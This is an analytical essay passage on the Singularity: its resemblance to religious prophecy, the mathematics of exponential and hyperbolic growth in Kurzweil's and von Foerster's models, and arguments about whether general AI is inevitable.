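Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with religion early on. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he required a singularitarian to see the Singularity as an entirely secular, non-mystical process, and not as the fulfilment of a religious prophecy or destiny. He had reason to be firm, given what he had written a few years earlier about superhuman Powers and the meaning of life. He was right that nothing supernatural happens in an intelligence explosion, and Geraci has never suggested otherwise. But his definition excluded only religious doctrines, so people who met it could still have religious habits of mind.

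Kurzweil half accepts the religious language. Geraci notes that he has called the work a "spiritual quest" and has written about the need for a new religion. Yudkowsky required a singularitarian to act, but Kurzweil requires only that a person understand the Singularity and have reflected on what it means for their own life. He adds that truly understanding it changes a person's view of life in general. That sounds like a conversion, though he also maintains that being a singularitarian is a matter of understanding, not faith. Geraci credits him and Moravec with stating their spiritual claims openly, which he thinks commentators often miss.

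Whether all this amounts to a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses one from the historian of religions David Chidester, who defines religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to things above and below the human. Transhumanist groups easily meet this definition, although most prefer to call themselves philosophical or scientific. Much science fiction and some of the philosophy of animal rights would probably meet it too. A definition that requires a god or regular worship would exclude nearly all of these. Geraci also uses Chidester's term "authentic fake" for a fraudulent practice that still serves a real religious function by giving people meaning and a community. But calling the Singularity a fraud assumes that it won't happen, which is disputed.

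It may be more useful to ask whether believers change their minds when the arguments change. Yudkowsky did when he stopped hurrying towards superintelligence and called for a halt. Vinge had never been certain, and neither man treated a good outcome as settled doctrine.

### Inherited or invented again?

The resemblance might exist because believers in the Singularity inherited a Christian story, or because people who fear death tend to invent similar stories wherever they live. Biologists face the same problem when two animals look alike. Bats and butterflies both have wings, but they did not inherit them from a shared winged ancestor.

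The historian David Noble made the boldest case for inheritance from religion in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), arguing that religious hopes had driven Western technology for about a thousand years. Medieval monks came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, and later inventors and engineers, including AI researchers, took over that hope. Noble meant this as literal history, not as a comparison. Geraci cites the book on this point and on technology that grew out of millenarianism, the expectation of a thousand-year reign of Christ.

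O'Gieblyn traces a narrower lineage, through Christians who thought people could bring about the resurrection themselves. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon tried to make an elixir of life that would imitate the resurrection's effects on the body. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov argued that people could now direct their own evolution and raise the dead. He wrote that the resurrection would be a task "not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour".

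In 1949 the French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed that a worldwide network of machines would one day allow human minds to merge. Their union would lead to what he called the Omega Point, at which humanity would break free of time and space and join with God. Teilhard believed that Christ was guiding evolution in this direction. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, kept much of the vision but removed God, and in a 1951 lecture suggested calling the result "transhumanism". O'Gieblyn considers the Omega Point an "obvious precursor" of Kurzweil's Singularity and describes transhumanist theories as a secular outgrowth of Christian beliefs about the end of the world.

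The link between Teilhard and Huxley is strong, since they were close friends and Huxley was adapting Teilhard's ideas. The links on either side of it are weaker. O'Gieblyn notes that "transhuman" first appeared in an 1814 English translation of Dante, in a passage about the poet's body changing as he rises into heaven, but a shared word doesn't necessarily mean a shared idea. She also says that transhumanists acknowledge Fedorov and Teilhard as forerunners, but people often choose their forerunners afterwards, as Vinge did.

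Descent from Christian theology also explains only part of the Singularity. Teilhard's theology is a plausible source for the idea that cosmic history has a direction and ends in the merger of minds, and for the hope of merging with the universe. Good came to the intelligence explosion through early computers, so that idea does not seem to need a theological source. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may therefore owe very little to Christian theology.

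Geraci claims that belief in uploading and in transcendently intelligent computers is the result of "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs" in Western culture. But he concedes that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted that people would want to upload their minds into robots. Historians often have to explain things in hindsight, so this does not refute his claim, but it leaves room for other explanations. Beth Singler, who contributed to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduce, offers one that is not specific to Christians. She argues that anxiety is the root of both the hopes and the fears that people express in apocalyptic visions of AI.

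To decide between these explanations, a researcher could compare people who know equally well how AI works but grew up in different religions or in none. If inheritance is the main cause, those who grew up expecting the Second Coming should be more inclined to expect the Singularity. Geraci asked robotics enthusiasts a simpler question, whether they had read any books of Apocalyptic AI. He found that 30 percent had read at least one, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. This shows that the books had many readers, but not how many of those readers agreed with them.

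Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He concluded that most Western robotics research does not depend on religious promises, and that faith in uploading has little to do with building a firefighting robot. He thought belief in the Singularity was more common among AI researchers, based partly on a complaint by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier that computer science departments were full of Singularity books.

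O'Gieblyn's own story is better evidence of how an inherited belief can work. At Bible school she had learned to divide history into stages, with the present as the second-to-last, just before Christ's kingdom. When she stopped believing in God, she missed this story about history more than God. In 2006, while she was working as a cocktail waitress in Chicago, a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It also divided history into stages and placed her just before the best one. She carried the book everywhere but worried about being seen with it. Eventually she took out her old study Bible to look for signs of the "cybernetic revolution" in its prophecies.

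The resemblance helps to explain her belief, because the book offered her a familiar story with what looked like scientific support. She writes that transhumanism promises "to restore, through science, the transcendent hopes that science itself has obliterated". But hers is only one case, and an unusual one, since by her own account most transhumanists are atheists and many see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment.

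### Outside Christian cultures

If Christianity is the cause, the hope should seem less natural where Christianity has had less influence, so Geraci looked at Japan. When Japanese factories first brought in industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers offered them flowers. In 1928 the inventor Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

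Shinto allows that manufactured objects can have *kami*, a spiritual power somewhat like what Western religions call the sacred. Buddhism can include robots too. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". Geraci warns against reading too much into the remark, because Mori thought everything has the Buddha-nature and denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious. Still, Mori's view gives robots a place in a religious picture of the world without requiring them to surpass people first, or requiring people to leave their bodies or wait for the end of history.

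This is good evidence that people can think about robots in religious terms without thinking apocalyptically. It is weaker evidence about where belief in the Singularity comes from, because Geraci compares Japanese ceremonies and remarks about existing robots with American books about the distant future. A fairer comparison would use Japanese books about the distant future. Geraci says the Japanese case needs considerably more data. In 2010 he also wrote that scholars had no idea how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there.

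Geraci later wrote a book comparing India with the United States. In an extract published by ThePrint, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he still traces the salvation promised by technology to Christian theology, but he also discusses political fear. He writes that apocalyptic thinking was everywhere in medieval Europe, especially as Europeans came into contact with Muslims, and that America's conflict with the Soviet Union later produced its own anxieties. If fear of an enemy can contribute to such visions, theology is at most part of the cause. Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the 2019 symposium, criticises Geraci's earlier work for missing the history and politics of race and colonialism.

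The belief has also spread beyond the cultures where it began. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese founder of the investment company SoftBank, has spoken enthusiastically about the Singularity for years. His case suggests that people can find the promise attractive without a Christian background, though not that Japan would have produced the idea independently, since he studied in California and may have picked it up from Americans. Christianity probably gave the American version much of its shape and vocabulary, but the evidence that it also supplied the wish to escape death is much weaker, since people in many cultures have had that wish.

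### Does the resemblance count against the forecast?

Geraci mostly does not argue that the resemblance to religion makes the predictions less likely to come true. In 2010 he wrote that the promises of Apocalyptic AI were important "whether or not they are plausible", because they affected how the public thought about robots. But in *Engineering Prophecies* he says that the connections with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies". He points out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, and asks why anyone should believe the latest one.

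The question is reasonable, because people who have heard many false alarms should want better evidence before they believe another. But the argument depends on which earlier predictions belong in the comparison. Most religious prophets relied on revelation, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec, as Geraci acknowledges, point to technical achievements. Their forecasts could equally well be compared with other predictions of seemingly miraculous machines, which have a mixed record. People told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane. It is also hard to draw conclusions from failed predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be left to record a successful one.

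Nuclear war is perhaps the clearest example of why a forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy cannot refute it. Nuclear war would bring fire from the sky and the sudden end of the existing order, much as in Revelation, and preachers have often made the connection, but the missiles are real. Judging how likely such a war is requires studying weapons, governments and past crises. Likewise, the case for an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI can keep improving AI.

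The resemblance to religion can still affect how much weight to give other people's confidence. If a man expects to become immortal by 2045 mainly because he is afraid of dying, his certainty is very weak evidence that it will happen, and others should judge the forecast by his arguments. The same is true of a critic's certainty if they dismiss the forecast mainly because it reminds them of religion.

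### What religious authorities say

People inside and outside the AI industry still use religious language. National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* describes increasingly religious talk in Silicon Valley, with predictions ranging from the destruction of humanity to a merger with AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) sums up the promise as a dream that technology will mend a broken world, prolong the body's life and free the mind from its physical limits. Thelot attributes the dream to Moravec, Kurzweil and their "more contemporary emissaries".

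Some Christians welcome transhumanism. O'Gieblyn met Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor who chaired the Christian Transhumanism Association and had argued that Christians could one day evangelise AI systems. Geraci and Robinson cite two critics. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld found that advocates of a digital afterlife were at odds with most of what Christianity promises, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson criticises transhumanism from a Jewish perspective. Transhumanists also debate whether an upload needs a body, and O'Gieblyn notices that they do so as if they were the first people to think of the question. Early Christians had a similar argument. Some, including Gnostics, held that only the soul would survive death, while others insisted that resurrection required a body.

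Pope Leo XIV has made AI one of the main concerns of his papacy. In May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the encyclical called for robust regulation and urged developers to put the common good ahead of profit. In paragraph 99 Leo writes that "so-called artificial intelligences" have no experiences and no body. He says they don't go through joy and pain, mature through relationships, or know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility means.

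Leo is writing there about AI systems, but his list of what they lack would also raise problems for uploading scanned human minds. A patternist thinks that everything important about a person is in the pattern and that the body is replaceable. Leo lists having a body, along with love and friendship, among the things that separate people from machines. A patternist could answer that an upload would at least remember having had a body, and that its friendships could continue.

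Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, when he addressed AI researchers and other experts at a meeting in the Vatican. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) offered five considerations, the first being that the future of AI "is not predetermined". He said that because human beings develop the technology, its future depends on their choices, and they have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes refuse its uses.

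This is nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil means when he calls the Singularity a destiny. The Catholic Church also teaches that history has an appointed end, but it believes that end depends on God. Pope Leo was talking about something engineers make, and he would not give their plans the same certainty.

Leo also warned against treating AI development as a race, because people focused only on the finishing line may forget those left behind. He said a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. If Leo is right, Vinge's prediction horizon is a reason to hold back from building the machine that would create it.

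His second consideration was that machines are tools and not persons. Leo objected to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, because someone harmed by such a system might then have only "a faceless entity" to confront, while the people responsible stayed out of sight. Kurzweil, by contrast, looks forward to a time when there is no distinction between human and machine.

Leo also said that people must keep effective control over decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, and he encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He said AI must never become an end in itself or serve only a privileged few. Finally, he said the most urgent challenge may be that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, able to put ethical principles into practice, even though many of those principles are already known.

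The Associated Press reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Many people in that campaign take superintelligence very seriously. They and the pope can disagree about what a machine could become, or about what happens after death, and still agree that someone should be able to stop a company from building it.

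## Does accelerating progress lead to a singularity?

Kurzweil's main argument for the forecast is that technology has improved faster and faster, so if the pattern continues, change will eventually become too fast for people to follow. In mathematics, though, a singularity can mean a date at which a quantity becomes infinite, and most kinds of fast growth have no such date.

### Three kinds of growth

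Let W be something that grows, such as the world's knowledge, and let dW/dt be the rate at which it grows at time t. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to W:

dW/dt = kW

If W doubles, it also grows twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, which doubles in about 23 years. The paper adds that exponential growth is very common and does not in itself make a quantity special.

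In double exponential growth, the growth rate k itself rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Hyperbolic growth is different again:

dW/dt = W^a, where a is greater than 1

When a is 2, doubling W makes it grow four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes six months, the second takes three months and the third six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into one year. In Chalmers's example, machines design their successors in ever shorter times, which also add up to a finite total.

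In the table, all three curves start at W = 1. The exponential uses k = 1, the hyperbola uses a = 2, and the double exponential uses Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = W + W ln W, where ln W is the natural logarithm of W.

| Time t | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
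| 3 | 20 | about 190 million | no value |

The double exponential becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity, and it does so sooner when a is larger, at t = 10 for a = 1.1 and at t = 0.5 for a = 3. If a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Nothing physical can become infinite, so a hyperbolic equation must stop being true before the date when it reaches infinity.

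### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil derives the law of accelerating returns in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He calls the speed of computation that a fixed sum can buy V, and the world's knowledge of how to build computers W. He first assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He then assumes that faster computers help people to learn faster, so that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

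dW/dt = c₂V

Replacing V in the second equation gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil's data showed something faster. In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. To explain this, the appendix adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

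N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is a double exponential, W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)).

The second level of growth comes entirely from the assumption about N. If spending levelled off, the model would go back to ordinary exponential growth. If spending rose in proportion to knowledge, dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil never measures W, so his data test only the predicted growth in computer speed, not the assumptions behind it. He considers the first assumption conservative because inventions tend to multiply each other's effects. But discoveries may get harder once people have made the easy ones, which would make the second assumption too optimistic.

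In the appendix, Kurzweil works through several hyperbolic equations, in which growth reaches infinity in a finite time. He rejects them because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with limited matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential, which is finite at every date. His law therefore contains no literal singularity.

### A human brain for $1,000

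Kurzweil fitted a formula to his data. S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 can buy:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

For 2023, the power is 1.23. Since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505, the right-hand side is 6.00 × 4.505 − 11.00, or 16.03. This makes S about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second. For 1900, the formula gives 10^−5, or one calculation every 28 hours.

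The appendix puts the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, based on what it would take to copy the function of each region. By this formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2023. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy in about 2031. The thousandfold difference between the estimates therefore moves the date by only eight years, if the growth continues.

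Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070, a desktop graphics card, went on sale in April 2023 for $599. At its peak it performs about 29 trillion operations (additions or multiplications) a second on 32-bit numbers, the usual format for graphics. That is about 4.9 × 10^13 operations a second per $1,000, roughly 1/220 of the formula's figure. Neural networks can often run on less precise 8-bit numbers, which the card handles about eight times as fast. Counting 8-bit operations instead gives 3.9 × 10^14 a second per $1,000, about 1/28 of the formula's figure.

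Part of the gap comes from an assumption Kurzweil states in the 2001 essay. His figures from 2000 onwards are for a type of calculation suited to neural networks, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional type. Without that factor of 100, his curve gives about 10^14 for 2023, only twice the card's figure for 32-bit numbers. Kurzweil thought partly analogue circuits might make the calculations especially cheap, but the leading AI chips are still digital. He also worked in constant dollars. Adjusting for inflation since 2000 would raise the card's figures by about three-quarters, although including the cost of the rest of the computer would lower them again.

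The curve more than doubles every year, so a 220-fold error equals only seven to eight years of growth. This is a respectable result for a formula more than twenty years old, but it concerns only hardware. Kurzweil calls enough hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, because the machine also needs the right software.

### The doomsday of November 2026

A much older extrapolation did predict a literal infinity, on a date that has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population at dates from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that because people can communicate and work together against nature, a larger human population might live better and grow faster.

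In their equation the growth of the population N is proportional to N^(1 + 1/k), and the best fit to the data was k = 0.990. This makes the power about 2.01, almost exactly that of the hyperbola in the table above. The solution, with the constants from the paper, is:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.990

For 1960, the bracket is 66.87, and 66.87^0.990 is about 64.1. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people.

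| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

2026.87 falls in mid-November. The paper's title gives the date as Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls this a joke and notes that the paper gives the date a margin of five and a half years either way.

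The formula could make the future look almost fixed. The paper calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. It also ran the formula backwards and calculated that the first human being lived 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Fitting two thousand years of data did not make the formula reliable outside that period.

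Von Foerster did not expect the world to end. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha's reading, its larger point was that one cannot predict a system that adapts from past data. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children.

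Something close to this happened without any worldwide control mechanism. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) reports that annual births per thousand people have fallen from 32 in 1960 to 16, and that women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five. The population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four billion, and another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022. Exponential growth would produce equal doubling times like these.

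The formula required the population growth rate to keep rising, but the rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Yet in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found that the total population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. Anyone who checked only the total would have kept trusting the formula for about thirty years after its central assumption failed.

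In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) tested for hyperbolic growth by plotting one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic, this value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000 the line was nearly straight and on course to reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points turned away from it. He also found that the fast hyperbolic pattern began only around 1700, so it lasted about three centuries rather than the two thousand years that von Foerster and his colleagues had supposed.

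Yakovenko links the pattern to fossil fuels. More people extracted more fuel, which supported more people, so both grew faster. He expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His account of the past is more convincing than this forecast, which comes from choosing a curve that bends just before it would reach infinity. In his data, the population was 8.06 billion in 2023. The population has been growing by about 70 million a year, so it has probably already passed his maximum.

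### Objections to extending the curve

Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, objected to Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that no point on an exponential curve is special. Suppose something doubles every year. On a chart that ends today, the last ten years account for 99.9 percent of the height, so growth seems to take off just before the end. On a chart drawn ten years later, today's value is about a thousandth of the new height, and the curve up to today looks flat. Kelly wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. He repeated the point in a 2026 podcast interview, which Gilman (2026) describes in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*.

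Kurzweil largely agreed. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he accepted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and said he did not mean a point of infinity by "singularity". But he argued that smooth growth can transform the world once it reaches a certain level. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the network that became the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed many people's lives.

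This is a good answer, but it means that no one can date the Singularity from the curve alone. Forecasters also need a reason to think that a particular level matters, such as an estimate of what the brain can do. Kelly's objection does not apply to von Foerster's hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a specific date, but that equation's predictions were wrong.

Critics also object to the way Kurzweil chooses milestones. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each one happened and how long the next took to arrive. The points fall close to a straight line, which seems to show that major events have been coming faster and faster.

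A list-maker could produce such a line without meaning to. People know far more about recent events than about ancient ones, so they may choose events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps then halve each time, from 4,000 years to 2,000 to 1,000, even if equally important things were happening throughout. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose events selectively by plotting fifteen different lists of major events, which showed a similar pattern. This makes it unlikely that he picked the events to suit himself, but it does not rule out a bias towards recent events that all the list-makers shared.

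The chart stopped about thirty years before the present. The journalist Kevin Drum extended its line, and Kelly reported that it seemed to put the Singularity in the present day. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", because the chart measures time on a logarithmic scale, and said the chart was only meant to show that there had been acceleration. If so, the milestones can't support a prediction about when the Singularity will come.

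The most common objection is that growth runs into limits. Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The standard equation for such a curve adds a ceiling, M:

dW/dt = kW(1 − W/M)

When W is 1 percent of the ceiling, it still grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate, so early data are of almost no use for locating the ceiling. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the rate has fallen to 90 percent and the slowdown may begin to show, but only a tenfold increase is left. Modis reaches a similar figure for Kurzweil's curve by assuming that its "knee", where it seems to turn sharply upwards, is the point at which an S-curve starts to fall behind an exponential. But as Kelly's argument implies, the knee of an exponential depends on how someone draws the chart,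 so it is doubtful evidence of a ceiling.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that successive S-curves together make up one long exponential. In the 2001 essay he counts five technologies in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one approached its limits, another took over, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to follow when engineers could no longer shrink flat ones.

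For progress to keep accelerating, each new technology has to arrive before the last one levels off, and has to go further. That happened four times in computing, which is reasonable evidence that it can happen again but no guarantee. Von Foerster's paper argued similarly that because population had stayed on the same growth curve through several technological revolutions, technology would probably keep up with population growth for at least three more generations. Technology did feed the growing population, but growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children.

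Kurzweil also accepts an ultimate ceiling. He thinks the limits of matter and energy will become an issue within a couple of centuries. He and Modis therefore disagree about how high the ceiling is, and neither the early part of an S-curve nor a list of past technologies can settle that.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which stops when it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. He also tries to show that Kurzweil's numbers are absurd. If progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, the fifteenth doubling takes about eight hours. But doubling times that halve each time describe hyperbolic growth, and Kurzweil's law is not hyperbolic. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, successive amounts of progress, each equal to twenty years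 at the 2000 rate, would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times keep shrinking, but more and more slowly. Bess's calculation therefore works only against a careless reading of Kurzweil, and his comparison to a chain reaction is the better argument.

### Why an intelligence explosion is different

Good's intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop in machine design, not on a historical trend. Past progress in computing matters mainly because it may lead to the first machine that can start the loop.

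The argument about milestones therefore doesn't apply to an intelligence explosion. Kelly's point about exponentials doesn't apply either, because the loop would have a real starting point, when machines could do the design work without people. Limits do matter, because an intelligence explosion could still follow an S-curve, and its importance would depend on how far above human ability the curve flattened.

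Kelly also doubted whether the loop could start. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind more intelligent than its own. People may be able to imagine a greater mind without being able to make one, or may make one that can't improve on itself. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains for technology, whereas people have already begun to model how their own brains work. Experiments will have to settle whether people can build a machine that keeps improving itself, and AI companies are now trying to build one.

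If the loop does start, its speed can be modeled by the equation dW/dt = W^a, where W is the ability of AI systems and a measures how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. If a is above 1, progress grows faster than exponentially until something stops it. If a is exactly 1, progress is exponential. If a is 0.5, a system that starts at W = 1 reaches only 36 by t = 10, while an exponential passes 22,000. AI would still be improving AI, but without an explosion, because the remaining problems would get harder faster than the machines got better at solving them. To estimate a, researchers would have to measure how much faster AI research goes as the systems improve, and whether that effect grows or fades, which charts of past computer prices do not show.

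Von Foerster's population had a feedback loop with a value of about 2, and it still did not explode. One reason it could not is that some steps take a minimum time. Shendruk calculates that the formula had the population doubling every six months by the end of 2025, but a pregnancy takes nine months. AI development has slow steps too, such as training a large model, running experiments and building chip factories, although machines might find ways to shorten them.

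The population loop also depended on people turning extra resources into more children, and it broke when they stopped. In a loop of AI research, machines would do the work that a growing number of people used to do. For now, though, companies decide whether to spend their earnings on the next system.

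## How is general AI made to seem inevitable?

The people building general AI can avoid explaining why they want it by saying that it is coming whatever anyone does and that careful people had better be the ones to build it. This complicates Davis's claim that a desire for the Singularity guides the work. A belief in inevitability can hide such a desire, but it can also motivate the work without one, because a company that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to build general AI even if its leaders dread the result.

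People have defended the belief that general AI is inevitable by appealing to a law of history, to what is technically possible, and to competition. Kurzweil used all three arguments in one 2001 talk, but they need different evidence, and one can fail while another holds.

### A law of history

In a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil called ever-faster progress "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution", because he saw technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution.

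Even if the pattern is real, it won't necessarily continue. A curve of computer prices records what engineers, investors and customers did, and they could act differently in the future. World population, for example, stayed near von Foerster's curve for decades, until parents chose to have smaller families.

Kurzweil asked whether war or ethical debate might stop the trend. He compared ethical debates to "stones in a stream", which the water runs around, and said that none had delayed a biological technology for even a week. One of his examples was the controversy over stem cells from human embryos. Later that year, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on such cells to existing lines.

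But Kurzweil also predicted that scientists would get around the controversy by making the cells they needed from skin cells. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells in 2006, and did the same with human cells a year later. Kurzweil was right that scientists would find a workaround, but Yamanaka has said that he wanted to avoid using embryos, so the ethical debate helped decide which technology he developed.

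Kurzweil mentioned war in the talk but did not explain why it would not stop progress. Bess points to October 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev came very close to nuclear war. If either had chosen differently, there might have been no computer industry left to continue that progress.

### If it can happen, it will

Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can does not depend on a law of history. He was more confident in the outcome than in any particular route to it. Fisher and Severini note that in his 1983 column, Vinge thought nobody could yet predict what process would bring about the Singularity, and that this did not matter. Ten years later, he cited the number of possible routes as a reason for confidence.

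Technical possibility alone does not make a technology inevitable. People first landed on the Moon in 1969, but nobody has walked there since 1972 because governments stopped paying for crewed landings.

The argument is stronger if it allows unlimited time. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone builds a superintelligence. The chance that nobody has done so after n years is 0.98^n, which is about 49 percent after 35 years and 13 percent after a century. If the yearly chance never falls, someone will almost certainly build one eventually. But if governments get better at controlling the technology, and the yearly chance halves every ten years, the total chance of anyone building one never rises above about 33 percent.

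So the claim that superintelligence will "eventually" arrive is only as certain as the assumption that people will keep trying about as hard as they do now. Even if its arrival were certain, a fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to the people alive during those years.

### Competition

Competition could explain why people would keep trying. Vinge thought advances in automation were so valuable that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to companies. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, called for researchers to give up some dangerous technologies. Kurzweil answered that Sun itself could not stop making more powerful computers without going out of business.

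Vinge's version has a difficulty, because he also thought that nobody would be able to control a superhuman machine, and it is hard to see what advantage a government gains from a machine it can't control. He might answer that no one ever has to choose the final step, because each advance before it is useful and fairly safe, and a competitor who skips one falls behind. Kurzweil similarly described human-level AI as "the inevitable end result of thousands of little steps", each just the next version of some company's product.

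Past attempts at restraint, such as the ban on biological weapons, give this argument mixed support. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The ban had allowed a rival to get ahead, much as Vinge would have predicted. But the United States did not restart its offensive programme, even after it accused the Soviet Union of cheating, so the race did not resume.

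Supersonic airliners are a better case for restraint. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land. Britain and France went ahead anyway with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines put only fourteen into service and the two governments never recovered their development costs. The American ban lasted half a century, until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

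In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists supersonic flight and nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. He adds that individuals usually adopt a new technology eventually, while those that stall, such as nuclear power, "tend to be collective political decisions".

These cases refute the claim that a ban always fails, but they don't show that a ban on general AI would work. Concorde offered faster travel, whereas general AI might help its owners with almost everything, including war. On the other hand, training a leading AI system requires large data centres and specialised chips, which are harder to hide than anthrax production. Whether a ban can hold depends on how much someone would gain by breaking it and how soon others would notice.

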